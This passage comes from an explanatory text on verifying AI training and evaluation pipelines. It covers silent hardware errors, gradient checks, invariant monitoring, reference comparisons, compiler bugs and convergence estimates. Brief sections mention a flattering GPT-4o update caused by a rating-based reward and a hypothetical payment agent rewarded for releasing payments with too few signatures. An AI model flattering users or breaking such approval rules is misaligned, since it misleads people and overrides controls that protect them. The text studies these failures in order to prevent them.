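How much mismatch is acceptable depends on the training method. Yu, Wang and colleagues studied on-policy distillation, in which a fixed teacher model scores every token that a student model writes. A 7-billion-parameter student learned equally well with over 200 times the standard mismatch, whereas two reinforcement learning methods broke down at about 12 and 60 times. One reason is that the distillation update vanishes once the student matches the teacher, no matter which sampler produced the answers. A smaller student did far worse at a mismatch that had only moderately harmed the larger one, so the larger student's limit did not carry over.

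### Hardware that miscalculates

Chips occasionally make arithmetic errors without any warning. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of such errors. They paired each with a healthy server and trained identical models on both. A compiler fixed the order of every operation, and all the healthy servers produced results identical to the last bit, so any difference within a pair had to come from faulty hardware.

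The errors were irregular. One server ran correctly for 450 steps before its model began to diverge. In the worst case, the error in the gradient was 5.1% of the gradient's size. When Ma and colleagues trained models from scratch, the weights on faulty and healthy servers drifted apart but the loss curves looked the same, so monitoring only the loss would not have revealed the errors.

Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral 7B on question-answering tasks. Most of the results from faulty servers were about as good as those from healthy hardware, and the answers differed no more than after a change of seed. But on one task, a faulty server produced a model with 0% accuracy, compared with 90.79% on the healthy one, because the loss had jumped near the end of training. A checksum test, which adds up each matrix product in a second way and compares the totals, regularly flagged errors on only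 one of the 15 servers. Ma and colleagues suggest recalculating part of the work on a spare machine and comparing the gradients.

### Three faults in serving Claude

In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described faults that had made Claude worse for some users over the previous weeks. Only one of the faults was clearly a numerical precision problem.

The first was a routing mistake that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. In the second, a misconfigured server occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai characters might appear in an English answer. This fault corrupted numbers, but rounding did not cause it.

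The third began with rounding. The model computed its probabilities in BF16, but the compiler converted some later steps to FP32, so the steps produced different results for which token was most probable, and sometimes that token was dropped. Engineers had worked around the problem in December 2024. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a separate compiler bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. The bug made the method return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools.

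Anthropic's evaluations did not pick up the decline that users reported. Anthropic says this was mainly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and the evaluations were too noisy. For example, if 0.8% of requests go wrong, a score can fall by at most 0.8 percentage points. That is less than the standard error of 1.3 points on a 1,000-question test with a true accuracy of 80%. Symptoms also varied between hardware platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens and developed more sensitive evaluations. It also said it would run evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use.

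### Measuring the noise floor

A tester can measure the noise floor of an experiment in four steps.

1. Repeat the run with nothing changed: the same seed, data, software, machine and batch size. If the results differ, some part of the system is still random, and the tester should find it or repeat the run often enough to measure its effect.
2. Change one thing that should not matter, such as the batch size, the number of GPUs or the type of GPU. Then restore it and change another.
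3. Calculate the quantity of interest for every run, and take the standard deviation. Differences in wording or in individual probabilities help to locate a cause, but they don't show whether the conclusion would change.
4. Treat differences between experimental conditions as noise if they are no larger than this spread could produce.

For example, suppose someone evaluates the honesty experiment's model fine-tuned on bad medical advice in six set-ups and gets honesty scores of 38.0, 38.6, 37.4, 38.3, 37.7 and 38.0. (These scores are invented.) Their standard deviation is 0.42 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 0.6 points. A cautious tester might ignore differences smaller than twice that, or 1.2 points. The fall from 55.1 to 38.0 that Hu and colleagues reported is far above this threshold, but the tester would ignore a difference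 of 0.8 points between two kinds of bad advice.

These six runs cover only the evaluation, so the tester also has to repeat the fine-tuning to find out how much rounding affects it. Yu, Wang and colleagues did this for two of their 16 training configurations. The final result varied by at most 1.5% between repeats, and they counted a configuration as a failure only if it was at least 20% worse than the standard one. The tester has to measure variation between seeds and between test questions separately, because it adds to the noise floor.

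Running both models in the same set-up doesn't remove the noise. Their near-ties between tokens occur in different places, so rounding can raise one score and lower the other. Batch-invariant kernels don't remove it either. They make a score repeatable, but an equally valid order of addition could have produced a different one.

A wide spread also needs an explanation before anyone calls it noise. The compiler bug at Anthropic appeared only at certain batch sizes, so this procedure would have recorded it as variation between set-ups. Repeating some runs in FP32 can help separate rounding from bugs. Rounding differences should shrink sharply, as they did for Yuan and colleagues, whereas a logic error will usually remain. Thinking Machines Lab warns against loosening a test's tolerance until it passes, because the discrepancy may be a real bug.

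### Repeatable errors

Exact repeatability makes faults easier to find, because any change in the output then has a definite cause. But it does not show that the output is right. The heated-bar program with half the heat source would return the same wrong temperature on every run, on any number of machines. An evaluation harness that misses half the violations can miss the same half each time. A sampler and trainer that share a faulty kernel can produce bit-identical results, so their measured mismatch will be zero.

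## Checking that a training program computes what was specified

If an error repeats on every run, a tester can recognise it only by knowing the correct result. For a training program, the tester can work out that result because the specification determines every gradient and update, apart from rounding.

A *silent error* is a fault that gives wrong results without a crash or a warning. Training programs are prone to them because the loss usually keeps falling even when the gradients are only roughly right. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the checks that Amazon runs on newly released models before its teams train them. In five models and three training frameworks, the checks found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. At least 16 of the silent ones occurred in runs that had passed a test for stable training.

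### Checks on a single batch

The check that takes the least work compares the program's gradient with a slope measured directly. The tester raises one weight by a small amount h, lowers it by h, and calculates (L(w + h) − L(w − h))/2h, where L is the loss. This *finite difference* should be close to the gradient for that weight. For example, if the loss is w³ and w is 1, the gradient is 3, and the finite difference is 3.01 with h = 0.1 and 3.0001 with h = 0.01. The error is proportional to h², so the tester can also check the order of accuracy here.

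The step h can't be too small, because dividing by it magnifies rounding error. In FP32 with h = 10⁻⁶, the result in this example could be wrong by a few hundredths, so testers usually run the check in 64-bit arithmetic. Sharp corners in the loss can also cause false alarms. The autoencoder's penalty |f| has a slope of 1 at f = 0.001, but with h = 0.01 the two points used in the finite difference straddle zero, and the result is 0.1. Testing every weight in a large network would take too long, so the tester can instead move all the weights together in a random direction v and compare the slope of the loss in that direction with g·v, where g is the gradient. This needs only two extra calculations of the loss.

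A program that correctly differentiates the wrong loss will pass this check, so testers also check the value of the loss at the start of training. An untrained classifier should give each of C classes a probability of about 1/C, for a loss of about ln C, or 2.3 for ten classes. When training starts from a published model, the loss should start close to that model's. Wen and colleagues found a framework that swapped the rows and columns of some weight matrices when it loaded the open model gpt-oss-20b. The matrices are square, so their shapes did not reveal the mistake. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, which is worse than the 12.2 from guessing uniformly among 200,000 tokens. The loss then fell, and the run passed the stability test.

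Another common check is to train repeatedly on one small batch, which a working network should be able to memorise. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, measured how many bugs this finds by planting 17 kinds of silent bug in working models. On 191 models not used to develop the test software, the check exposed only 22% of the planted bugs. It is good at finding a learning rate of zero, but it misses models that ignore part of their input or leave a layer unused, because they can still memorise a few examples.

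The torchtest2 software runs 18 quick checks, typically in about a second, and found 78% of the same bugs. One check replaces the first example in a batch with a copy of the second and tests whether the outputs for the other examples change. It exposed a real bug in GCViT, an image classifier from a widely used library. The classifier's prediction for one image depended on which other images were in the batch. In an evaluation, a tester could easily mistake this bug's effect for the batch-size noise described earlier.

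The 78% probably overstates how well the checks would do in practice, since Gwardys designed both the checks and the planted bugs. Gwardys therefore also looked at two collections of real bugs. The first had 28 PyTorch bug reports from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Of these, 13 described crashes, six were questions, and nine described silent errors. Only three of the nine silent errors were in the model, where torchtest2 could find them. The second collection had 18 silent errors published with TrainCheck, a tool that monitors training runs, and again only three were in the model. The other 21 of the 27 silent errors were in places such as the training loop, the data loading, the communication between GPUs or the compiler.

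### Training on problems with known answers

To test the training loop as well, the tester can generate data from a known model and see whether training recovers the model's parameters. Suppose y = 3a − 2b plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, where a and b are independent and each have a variance of 1. A correct program that fits n examples should recover the 3 and the −2 with a standard error of about 0.5/√n, which is 0.05 for 100 examples and 0.005 for 10,000.

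Suppose the program also applies an unintended penalty that shrinks both parameters by 1%, to 2.97 and −1.98. Sampling noise hides the mistake with 100 examples, but with 10,000 the first parameter is six standard errors too low. A correct program's error halves each time the number of examples quadruples, while this program's error in the first parameter levels off at 0.03.

In a network with several layers, different weights can produce the same outputs, so the tester has to compare outputs instead of weights. Training may also get stuck, so a bad result doesn't prove there is a bug. With a language model, the tester can use a different known answer, the lowest achievable loss. Suppose a program generates text by choosing A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, independently each time. No model's average loss on this text can stay below −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 in the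 long run. On 10,000 new tokens, a perfect model's loss should be within about 0.013 of that. A loss of 0.2 would mean that the model has access to the token it is supposed to predict, perhaps because the targets are out of position.

#### The speed of training

These tests check where training ends up, so they miss bugs that only change how fast it gets there. Finding those bugs requires a problem with a known convergence rate, as in an order-of-accuracy test. The simplest is the loss w², which has a minimum at zero and a curvature (second derivative) of 2. Its gradient is 2w, so a gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 gives w − 0.1 × 2w = 0.8w. Each step multiplies the error by 0.8, so the fraction remaining after ten steps is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107.

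Suppose four devices share the work. Each calculates the average gradient over a quarter of the batch, and the program should add the four averages and divide by four. If the communication routine already divides by four and the programmer does so again, the gradient is a quarter of the correct size. Each step then multiplies the error by 0.95, so 0.599 of it remains after ten steps. The loss still falls smoothly, but to 36% of its initial value instead of 1%. On a real network, where nobody knows how fast the loss should fall, this would look like slow training.

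| Devices | Error left after ten steps, correct program | Factor per step with the extra division | Error left after ten steps with the extra division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.107 | 0.800 | 0.107 |
| 2 | 0.107 | 0.900 | 0.349 |
| 4 | 0.107 | 0.950 | 0.599 |
| 8 | 0.107 | 0.975 | 0.776 |

A test on one device would miss the bug. Tuning the learning rate would hide it, since an engineer with four devices might settle on 0.4 and get exactly the behaviour that 0.1 should have given. The mistake would reappear when someone moved the program to eight devices. Even without a known rate, an engineer can check for the bug by changing the number of devices while keeping the total batch the same, and seeing whether training speeds up or slows down.

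Most language models train with the *Adam* optimiser or a variant of it, and Adam would largely hide this bug. It keeps running averages of each weight's gradient, m, and squared gradient, v, and updates the weight by ηm/(√v + ε). If every gradient is four times too small, m and √v are both four times too small, so their ratio stays the same. Only ε, typically 10⁻⁸, prevents exact cancellation. In the quadratic example, Adam's first step moves the weight by almost exactly 0.1 in both programs.

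The bug also does less damage under Adam, but it can still affect training in the many programs that *clip* gradients, scaling them down if their overall size exceeds a limit. With a limit of 1, the correct gradient of 2 would shrink to 1, while the faulty gradient of 0.5 would stay unchanged. A tester should therefore run the quadratic problem with plain gradient descent, or compare the gradients before Adam processes them.

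Wen and colleagues found a scaling error of this kind in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Splitting layers across eight GPUs gave some weights eight times their correct gradient, because the program summed values that were already totals. Adam would have cancelled most of this error too, because it scales each weight's update separately.

### Rules that must hold during training

Artificial problems can't reproduce every condition of a full-sized run, so a tester can also monitor the real run for violations of a *training invariant*, a relation that must hold at every step if training is correct. For example, a call to the optimiser should change the weights. Writing invariants by hand for every framework would take a lot of work. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) automates this work with TrainCheck.

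They first collected 88 silent errors with known causes, mostly from public bug reports. User code caused 32% of them, training frameworks another 32%, mathematical operations and hardware 12% each, and compilers 8%. In one case, a program enlarged images to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels instead of 224 × 224, and its loss and accuracy kept changing as if nothing were wrong.

TrainCheck infers invariants in four steps.

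1. It runs example programs that are believed to be correct, such as official tutorials, and records their function calls and the state of the model and optimiser.
2. It fills in templates to make candidate rules. One template requires two quantities to be equal, and another requires one event to happen during another. Others concern the order of calls, their inputs and their outputs.
3. It sorts the recorded cases into those that obey each rule and those that break it.
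4. It looks for a condition that holds in all the obeying cases and in none of the others. If it finds one, it keeps the rule with that condition attached. If not, it discards the rule.

The fourth step matters for rules that usually fail. When several GPUs share a model, each holds a different part of most layers but a full copy of the small normalisation layers. The rule "weights are equal on different GPUs" therefore failed 38 times for every time it held. A tool that kept only rules with a high success rate would have discarded it, but TrainCheck kept it for weights that are not split between GPUs.

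That rule would have caught a bug in BLOOM-176B, an open language model trained in 2022 on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. Its optimiser clipped the gradients of the copied layers on the first GPU only, so the copies drifted apart. The loss and accuracy looked normal, and the developers took 10 days to notice the bug and another nine to merge the copies and limit the damage. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, where merging the copies after 4,000 steps raised the test loss by 4.7%. TrainCheck found the violation in the third step, right after clipping began, using a rule it had learned from a two-GPU run with a different optimiser.

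TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 reproduced real errors no more than one step after they occurred. Methods that look for unusual losses, accuracies or gradient sizes found two. TrainCheck missed a wrongly calculated number of training steps and a fault in saving the model, because it does not track the variables involved.

These results depend on having suitable examples to learn from. When Jiang, Zhou and colleagues drew five tutorials at random from the relevant frameworks, the average detection rate for the 18 errors was 76%. When the rules came from five or six related programs, under 2% of them raised false alarms, but six programs can yield about 3,000 rules, so this can still mean many false alarms. In one investigation, 48 of 100 reported violations were irrelevant, for instance because the new model did not use a function that the example had used.

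TrainCheck would probably miss the extra division by four. It stores a fingerprint of each array, which shows whether two arrays are equal but not how large their values are. All four devices would hold the same wrong gradient, and the optimiser would still change the weights. TrainCheck also does not work with compiled programs or follow code written in languages other than Python.

### Comparing with a reference implementation

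The most direct way to find a wrong gradient is to calculate it again with a *reference implementation*, a simple, trusted version of the program. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a tool now called nnTrace, compares a program that runs on several GPUs with a version that runs on one. Both start from the same weights and process the same data for one step. TTrace then reassembles the arrays split across the GPUs and compares them with the reference's, module by module.

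Rounding makes the two versions disagree slightly. To estimate how much disagreement to expect, TTrace runs the reference twice, the second time with its inputs randomly changed by about the size of a rounding error. The differences between these runs show how much each module amplifies rounding, and TTrace uses them to set a separate threshold for acceptable disagreement in each array. Under assumptions about the network's smoothness, Jiang, Fu and colleagues prove that differences in activations should grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. In their experiments, rounding differences stayed around the precision of BF16, while two bugs produced differences about 100 times as large.

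In the quadratic example, the fault also causes a much larger difference than rounding would. TTrace measures disagreement as |A − B|/|A|, where A is the reference's array and B is the other program's. At w = 1, the correct gradient is 2 and the faulty one is 0.5, so the relative difference is 0.75. BF16 rounding would cause a relative difference of less than 0.01.

An error in one module makes every later module look wrong too. To find the source, TTrace gives each module the same inputs in both programs, so that only the faulty module's outputs differ. In one case, the program selected the wrong word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. TTrace found this bug in 54 seconds, whereas the loss took 4,000 steps, or six hours and 40 minutes of training, to change by 3%.

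Jiang, Fu and colleagues collected 11 known bugs in the widely used training framework Megatron-LM and a companion library, and TTrace detected all of them. Two of the bugs scaled the loss incorrectly, much like the extra division by four. The researchers then tried many combinations of settings in the latest versions and found three new bugs, which NVIDIA confirmed. The new bugs are stronger evidence that TTrace works, since nobody had selected them in advance.

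#### Choosing the reference

A reference can share a bug with the program under test. Wen and colleagues argue that this is especially likely when a framework has just added support for a new model, because its single-GPU and multi-GPU versions may use the same new code. They instead compare gradients with those from the implementation that came with the model, processing each document separately on a CPU. They allow a difference of up to four times the noise floor. In the cases they examined, correct programs differed by up to 3.44 times the noise floor, and the faulty programs that failed the check differed by at least 4.35 times, so the limit leaves little room for error.

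Their comparisons with references first revealed 29 of the 32 silent problems. Many of these lay outside the gradient calculation. One framework's *loss mask*, which selects the tokens that a model learns from, left out the token that ends a reply, so GLM-5.3-Flash would not have learned when to stop. Another program lost the optimiser's step count when it resumed an interrupted run. The loss then differed from an uninterrupted run's by up to 3.7%, compared with 0.02% between repeated correct runs.

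A third case could affect the honesty experiment directly. With weights stored in BF16 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step did not change. Neighbouring BF16 numbers near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, so an update of 0.000005 is lost to rounding. The loss looked normal. An experimenter whose program had this fault might conclude that training on bad medical advice does little harm, when most of the updates had never changed the weights. Counting how many weights change in one step would reveal the fault.

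Engineers who modify a working program can use the old version as the reference. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers sometimes rewind a run by several steps after changing the code, then check that the loss matches the earlier values to the last bit. This is worthwhile because changes are frequent. In three months, engineers restarted training 9,582 times to adjust code or data. An exact match shows that the change did no harm on those steps, but any mistake in the original program remains.

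### Proving that two programs are equivalent

A comparison covers only the inputs and settings that the tester tries. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) instead proves that a plan for dividing a model among GPUs gives the same result as the undivided model for every possible input. The tool represents the divided and undivided models as graphs of mathematical operations and compares their formulas. For the gradient in the quadratic example, with averages g₁ to g₄ from the four devices, the correct formula is (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄)/4, and the faulty one divides the same sum by 16. The formulas use exact real numbers, so there is no rounding and no threshold to choose.

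A large model's formulas are too long to compare all at once. TrainVerify divides the graph into stages, proves each stage equivalent, and links the proofs. It also replaces large arrays with small ones of the same structure, after showing that the result carries over. It verified plans for Llama 3 (405 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion), taking up to half a day for the largest.

The proof covers only the plan, so the software and hardware that carry it out can still introduce errors. Lu and colleagues leave out compilers, GPU kernels and communication software because verifying them all would be impractical. Such a proof therefore could not have ruled out the compiler bug that affected Claude.

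Researchers disagree about which approach is better. Lu and colleagues think numerical comparison makes it hard to tell bugs from rounding error, and that small tests can miss faults that appear only at full scale. To show how hard bugs can be to find by other means, they cite a loss-scaling error in Megatron-LM that took months of discussion to pinpoint. Jiang, Fu and colleagues rejected a proof-based method because tools cannot extract formulas from complex programs with custom kernels. TrainVerify avoids this problem by using nnScaler, a framework that already produces an explicit plan. To use TrainVerify, a team whose framework does not produce such a plan would first need to adapt the framework, while adding TTrace to Megatron-LM takes fewer than ten lines of code.

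### Faults in the compiler

Compilers need their own tests. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, turns a model's program into faster code, for example by combining several operations into one. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 19% of the issues PyTorch's developers marked as high priority over a year were about wrong results from compiled models. One such bug prevented the open language model OLMo from training successfully.

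Li and colleagues studied 116 of these bugs. The most common kind, at 22%, involved operations that overwrite values in memory. Suppose y is another name for part of an array x, and the program doubles x in place. The values in y should double as well, but a compiler that doesn't account for the shared memory may produce code that still uses the old ones. Five existing testing tools together found only 34% of the bugs in Li and colleagues' benchmark. Their own tool used a language model to modify existing tests so that they resembled past failures, and found 23 new bugs, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed.

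An experimenter who isn't testing the compiler can run a few steps with and without compilation and compare the gradients against the noise floor. The comparison should use the same model, settings and text lengths as the real run, because many of these bugs appear only with particular inputs or sequences of operations. Comparing compiled code on two kinds of hardware gives much weaker evidence. Wen and colleagues cite a study in which comparing results from CPUs and GPUs missed 30 of 31 silent bugs.

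### Correct programs with the wrong aim

All of these checks take the specification as given. Comparison with the model's official format exposed the missing end-of-reply token before training began because the official format included it. If the official format had also omitted the token, the comparison would have passed and the model would still not have learned to stop.

Rewards can have the same problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model too flattering. OpenAI said this was partly because it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another reward that had kept flattery in check. By that account, the program was learning from the rewards it had been given, so checking its gradients would not have revealed the problem.

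The same could happen to an agent like those in the rule-breaking experiment. Suppose a company trains it with a reward of 1 for each payment it releases, and the reward program ignores the number of signatures. Releasing a payment with one signature earns the full reward, so a correct optimiser makes that behaviour more likely. The gradients still match their finite differences, the copies of the weights still agree, and the four-device program still matches the single-device one.

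A dataset can also differ from the experimenter's description of it. Suppose the bad medical advice in the honesty experiment averaged 50 words and the ordinary advice averaged 200. Fine-tuning would teach the model to give shorter answers as well as worse ones, and either change could affect its honesty score. To separate the two effects, the experimenter would have to notice the difference in length and train another copy of the model on sound advice that also averaged 50 words.

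## Refining an experiment until its answer settles

A correct program can still return a number that would change if the experimenter trained for longer, used more data or gave an agent more time. Similarly, the heated-bar simulation can be free of mistakes and still be a third of a degree out because its cells are too large. Solution verification means estimating this remaining error. Roy notes that engineers have to repeat it for every simulation that differs significantly from earlier ones.

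### Estimating an error without knowing the answer

With a manufactured solution, two grids are enough to measure the order of accuracy, because the tester knows the exact answer. In a real problem the exact answer is one more unknown, so the engineer needs a third grid. In the asymptotic range, the result at a spacing h is approximately

f(h) = f₀ + g·hᵖ,

where f₀ is the exact answer, g is a constant and p is the order. Call the results from the coarse, medium and fine grids f₃, f₂ and f₁, with each spacing r times smaller than the one before. Subtracting neighbouring results cancels f₀, and dividing one gap by the other cancels g:

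p = ln((f₃ − f₂)/(f₂ − f₁)) / ln(r).

The engineer can then estimate the exact answer:

f₀ ≈ f₁ + (f₁ − f₂)/(rᵖ − 1).

This is *Richardson extrapolation*, which the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson published in 1911. The bar program, with its heat source corrected, gives 10.32, 10.08 and 10.02 degrees for cells of 4, 2 and 1 millimetres. The differences between successive results are 0.24 and 0.06, so the observed order is 2, which matches the theoretical order, and the extrapolated temperature is 10.02 − 0.06/3 = 10.00 degrees. An observed order of 1.3 would have suggested that the cells were still too large for the formula to apply.

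Roache proposed the *grid convergence index* in 1994 so that engineers would report the remaining uncertainty in a uniform way. It is

GCI = F × |(f₁ − f₂)/f₁| / (rᵖ − 1),

where F is a safety factor, usually 1.25 if three grids were used to measure the order and 3 if the engineer ran only two and assumed it. For the bar, the index is 1.25 × (0.06/10.02)/3, or about 0.25%. The factor of 1.25 comes from experience, not proof. Engineers aim for a band that contains the exact answer about 95% of the time.

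Roy emphasises methods based on Richardson extrapolation because they apply equally to any numerical method. They need only the outputs, so an experimenter can put evaluation scores into the same formulas. Suppose a model scores 0.62, 0.70 and 0.74 as the experimenter doubles some setting twice. Each doubling corresponds to halving h. The gaps between scores are 0.08 and 0.04, so the order is 1 and the extrapolated score is 0.74 + 0.04 = 0.78. The index is 1.25 × 0.04/0.74, or 6.8%, which gives a band around 0.74 from 0.69 to 0.79.

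### The same scores with sampling noise

That calculation assumes that the scores contain no other error. Suppose each score is the proportion of correct answers to 200 independent questions. Each score then has a standard error of about 0.03, and each gap has a standard error of more than 0.04, which is as large as the second gap. In the next table, only the middle score changes, by about one standard error in each direction.

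| Middle score | First gap | Second gap | Order | Extrapolated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.07 | −0.49 | None, because the gaps are growing |
| 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 3.46 | 0.74 |

The three rows support different conclusions: the score is accelerating, it will rise by another four points, or it has settled. Even if the true scores were exactly 0.62, 0.70 and 0.74, about half of all repetitions would give no usable order, because the second gap would be negative or larger than the first. Measuring the order with a standard error of 0.25 would take roughly 15,000 questions at each setting. Asking the same questions at every setting usually reduces the noise in the gaps, but the experimenter has to measure by how much.

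Roy's limit of a hundredth for the other errors in a solver is stricter still. Here it would require a standard error of 0.0004, which would take about 1.2 million questions. A solver can meet the limit by running more iterations, but few safety evaluations have even 1,200 questions.

### Three obstacles in learned models

Even with unlimited questions, a trained model's error would be hard to estimate because of the same three obstacles that Jakeman and colleagues found in code verification, all of which concern training.

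Theory gives a convergence rate for only a few kinds of model, such as Gaussian processes and some polynomial expansions. An engineer who expects an order of 2 and observes 1 knows that something is wrong, but an experimenter working with a neural network has no expected order to compare with the observed one.

There is also no general procedure for refining a network. Halving the size of the cells refines the whole bar uniformly, but with a network the experimenter has to decide which of the width, depth, amount of data, number of training steps and learning rate to change together. A wider network can represent better solutions, but it may train worse at the old learning rate. Two people can therefore refine the same experiment differently and reach different answers without either making a mistake.

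Finally, the error often stops falling because training has ended at a poor solution. Suppose that limited data contributes an error of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01 at successive doublings, and that imperfect optimisation adds 0.05 each time. The experimenter sees 0.09, 0.07 and 0.06, calculates an order of 1 and extrapolates to 0.05. That is the correct limit for this training procedure, but not for the network or the data, because a better optimiser could go below it. Fitting a polynomial by least squares avoids this problem, because a computer can find the best coefficients almost exactly.

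Jakeman and colleagues still advise researchers to run and report convergence tests. They consider the usual single score on held-out data insufficient because it does not show how the error depends on the amount of data or the complexity of the model. Where a full study would take too many resources, they suggest focusing on the error at the model size and amount of data intended for deployment.

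### Refining the training run

The *learning rate* is the closest equivalent in training to a grid spacing, because gradient descent approximates a smooth downhill path with finite steps. If the experimenter halves the learning rate and doubles the number of steps, the distance from the smooth path should also halve, so the theoretical order is 1. For the loss w², starting from w = 1, ten steps at a rate of 0.1 end at 0.1074, twenty at 0.05 end at 0.1216, and forty at 0.025 end at 0.1285. The observed order is 1.03, and Richardson extrapolation gives 0.1351, close to the smooth path's endpoint of e⁻², which is 0.1353.

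On a language model, random batches and the Adam optimiser complicate the theory, and people choose a learning rate because it trains well, not because it follows the smooth path. In the honesty experiment, halving the learning rate would test whether the fall in honesty depends on the step size. If the score stays the same, the fall probably doesn't depend on it. But the score can also stay the same because of rounding, which erased most of the updates in the low-precision run that Wen and colleagues examined. Lowering the learning rate there would erase even more updates, and the honesty score would settle at the original model's value.

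Each additional *training step* reduces the error on w² by a fixed factor. No theorem gives a corresponding rate for honesty, but researchers have measured some regularities in how weights change. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes most of the improvement in reasoning from reinforcement learning to one dominant component of the change in the weights. Across 13 models and 10 algorithms, this component moves in a nearly straight line during training. The AlphaRL method uses this line to extrapolate the final weights from a short early stretch of training. The paper reports that this speeds up training by up to 2.5 times while keeping over 96% of the reasoning performance.

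This is similar to Richardson extrapolation, but it relies on an observed pattern in reasoning scores. A rare unsafe behaviour could depend on the parts of the weight change that the extrapolation leaves out.

A behaviour can also look settled long before it is. Suppose, as an invented example, that a trait appears in 0.1% of answers and training doubles its odds every 100 steps. After 300 steps it appears in 0.8% of answers. Up to that point, a test with 200 questions would usually find two cases or fewer at each checkpoint, and the curve would look flat. After 1,000 steps the trait would appear in 51% of answers. So a flat line at zero is weak evidence that more training would be safe, especially if the reward favours the trait.

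Even a real plateau may occur in only one run. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, for 600 steps on rewards that it chose for its own answers. All 60 runs, 30 with each of two ways of asking for the reward, started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. Some of the resulting models claimed human feelings, some wrote hyphenated nonsense, and one praised its own answers as complete and well structured. Zhong calls it a toy project, and most safety training has a more definite reward. Still, nobody could have used a long plateau in one of these runs to predict where the next seed would end. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a possible reason, which it calls rich-get-richer dynamics, where small early differences in how common a behaviour is can grow during training.

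### More data and larger networks

For a simple model, the error from limited data shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so the order of convergence is one half. Jakeman and colleagues suggest looking for this rate in a large network of fixed size. While the rate holds, adding examples should keep reducing the error. Once the error levels off, what remains is more likely to come from the network or the optimiser than from limited data.

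A refinement study has to add data without changing the mixture. Hu and colleagues reported deception rates for 0%, 5%, 30% and 50% bad medical advice, but each percentage is a different treatment with its own correct answer, so comparing them is not a refinement study. An experimenter could run one by doubling the number of examples while keeping the share of bad advice at 30%. If the deception rate changed by less than the noise floor, the experimenter could call it settled for that mixture.

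*Model size* is harder to treat as a refinement. A larger Llama is a different model with its own degree of honesty, and there is no ideal Llama of infinite size that the smaller ones approximate. Training loss usually falls predictably as size increases, but honesty under pressure may not change predictably. If honesty scores level off, size may no longer matter, the larger models may have had too little training data, or the benchmark may be too easy to separate them.

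The *width of a sparse autoencoder* is the number of directions it can use. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that the error in approximating the activations falls roughly as a power of the width. The accuracy of the deception direction follows no such law, and it can get worse as the autoencoder widens because one direction often splits into several narrower ones. A direction for deception might become one for false sales claims and another for hidden motives. The best single direction could then classify fewer texts correctly, even though the pair would do better than the original. If accuracy levels off, the experimenter should try combinations of directions before concluding that the autoencoder has found all it can.

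### Scaling laws and convergence theorems

The regular fall of the training loss is an example of a *scaling law*, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ,

where L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. With only one of the two fractions, this is the formula behind Richardson extrapolation, with 1/N or 1/D in place of h.

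An engineer derives the order 2 from the bar's equations before running anything, so a program that returns 1 must depart from those equations somehow. Researchers instead estimate the exponents in a scaling law from the runs themselves. If a bug made every run learn 10% less from its data, the fitted constants would shift to match the affected results, and the curve might look just as smooth.

The fitted values also depend on the fitting procedure. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) recovered the data from one of DeepMind's graphs and refitted the same formula. The exponent for data changed from 0.28 to 0.37, and the remaining loss E from 1.69 to 1.82. With the old exponent, doubling the data removes 18% of the loss that comes from limited data. With the new one, it removes 22%. The original fit had apparently stopped before it reached the best values. Numerical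 analysts call this incomplete iteration, and it is one of the errors that solution verification is meant to catch.

Scores on tasks are less regular than loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that only 39% of the published cases it examined closely followed a linear scaling law, and that seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could change the trend completely. A scaling law is a reasonable basis for planning a larger run in the same set-up, but a much weaker one for calling a departure from the trend a bug or for predicting an honesty score that nobody has measured at that scale.

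### More attempts

The number of *attempts per question* is the only setting with an exact theory, provided that the attempts are independent. If a model breaks a rule with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one violation in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The average rate per attempt does not change with k, but the estimate of it becomes more precise as k grows. The average is useful for predicting how many payments will go wrong, while the chance of at least one violation is more relevant when an opponent can keep trying.

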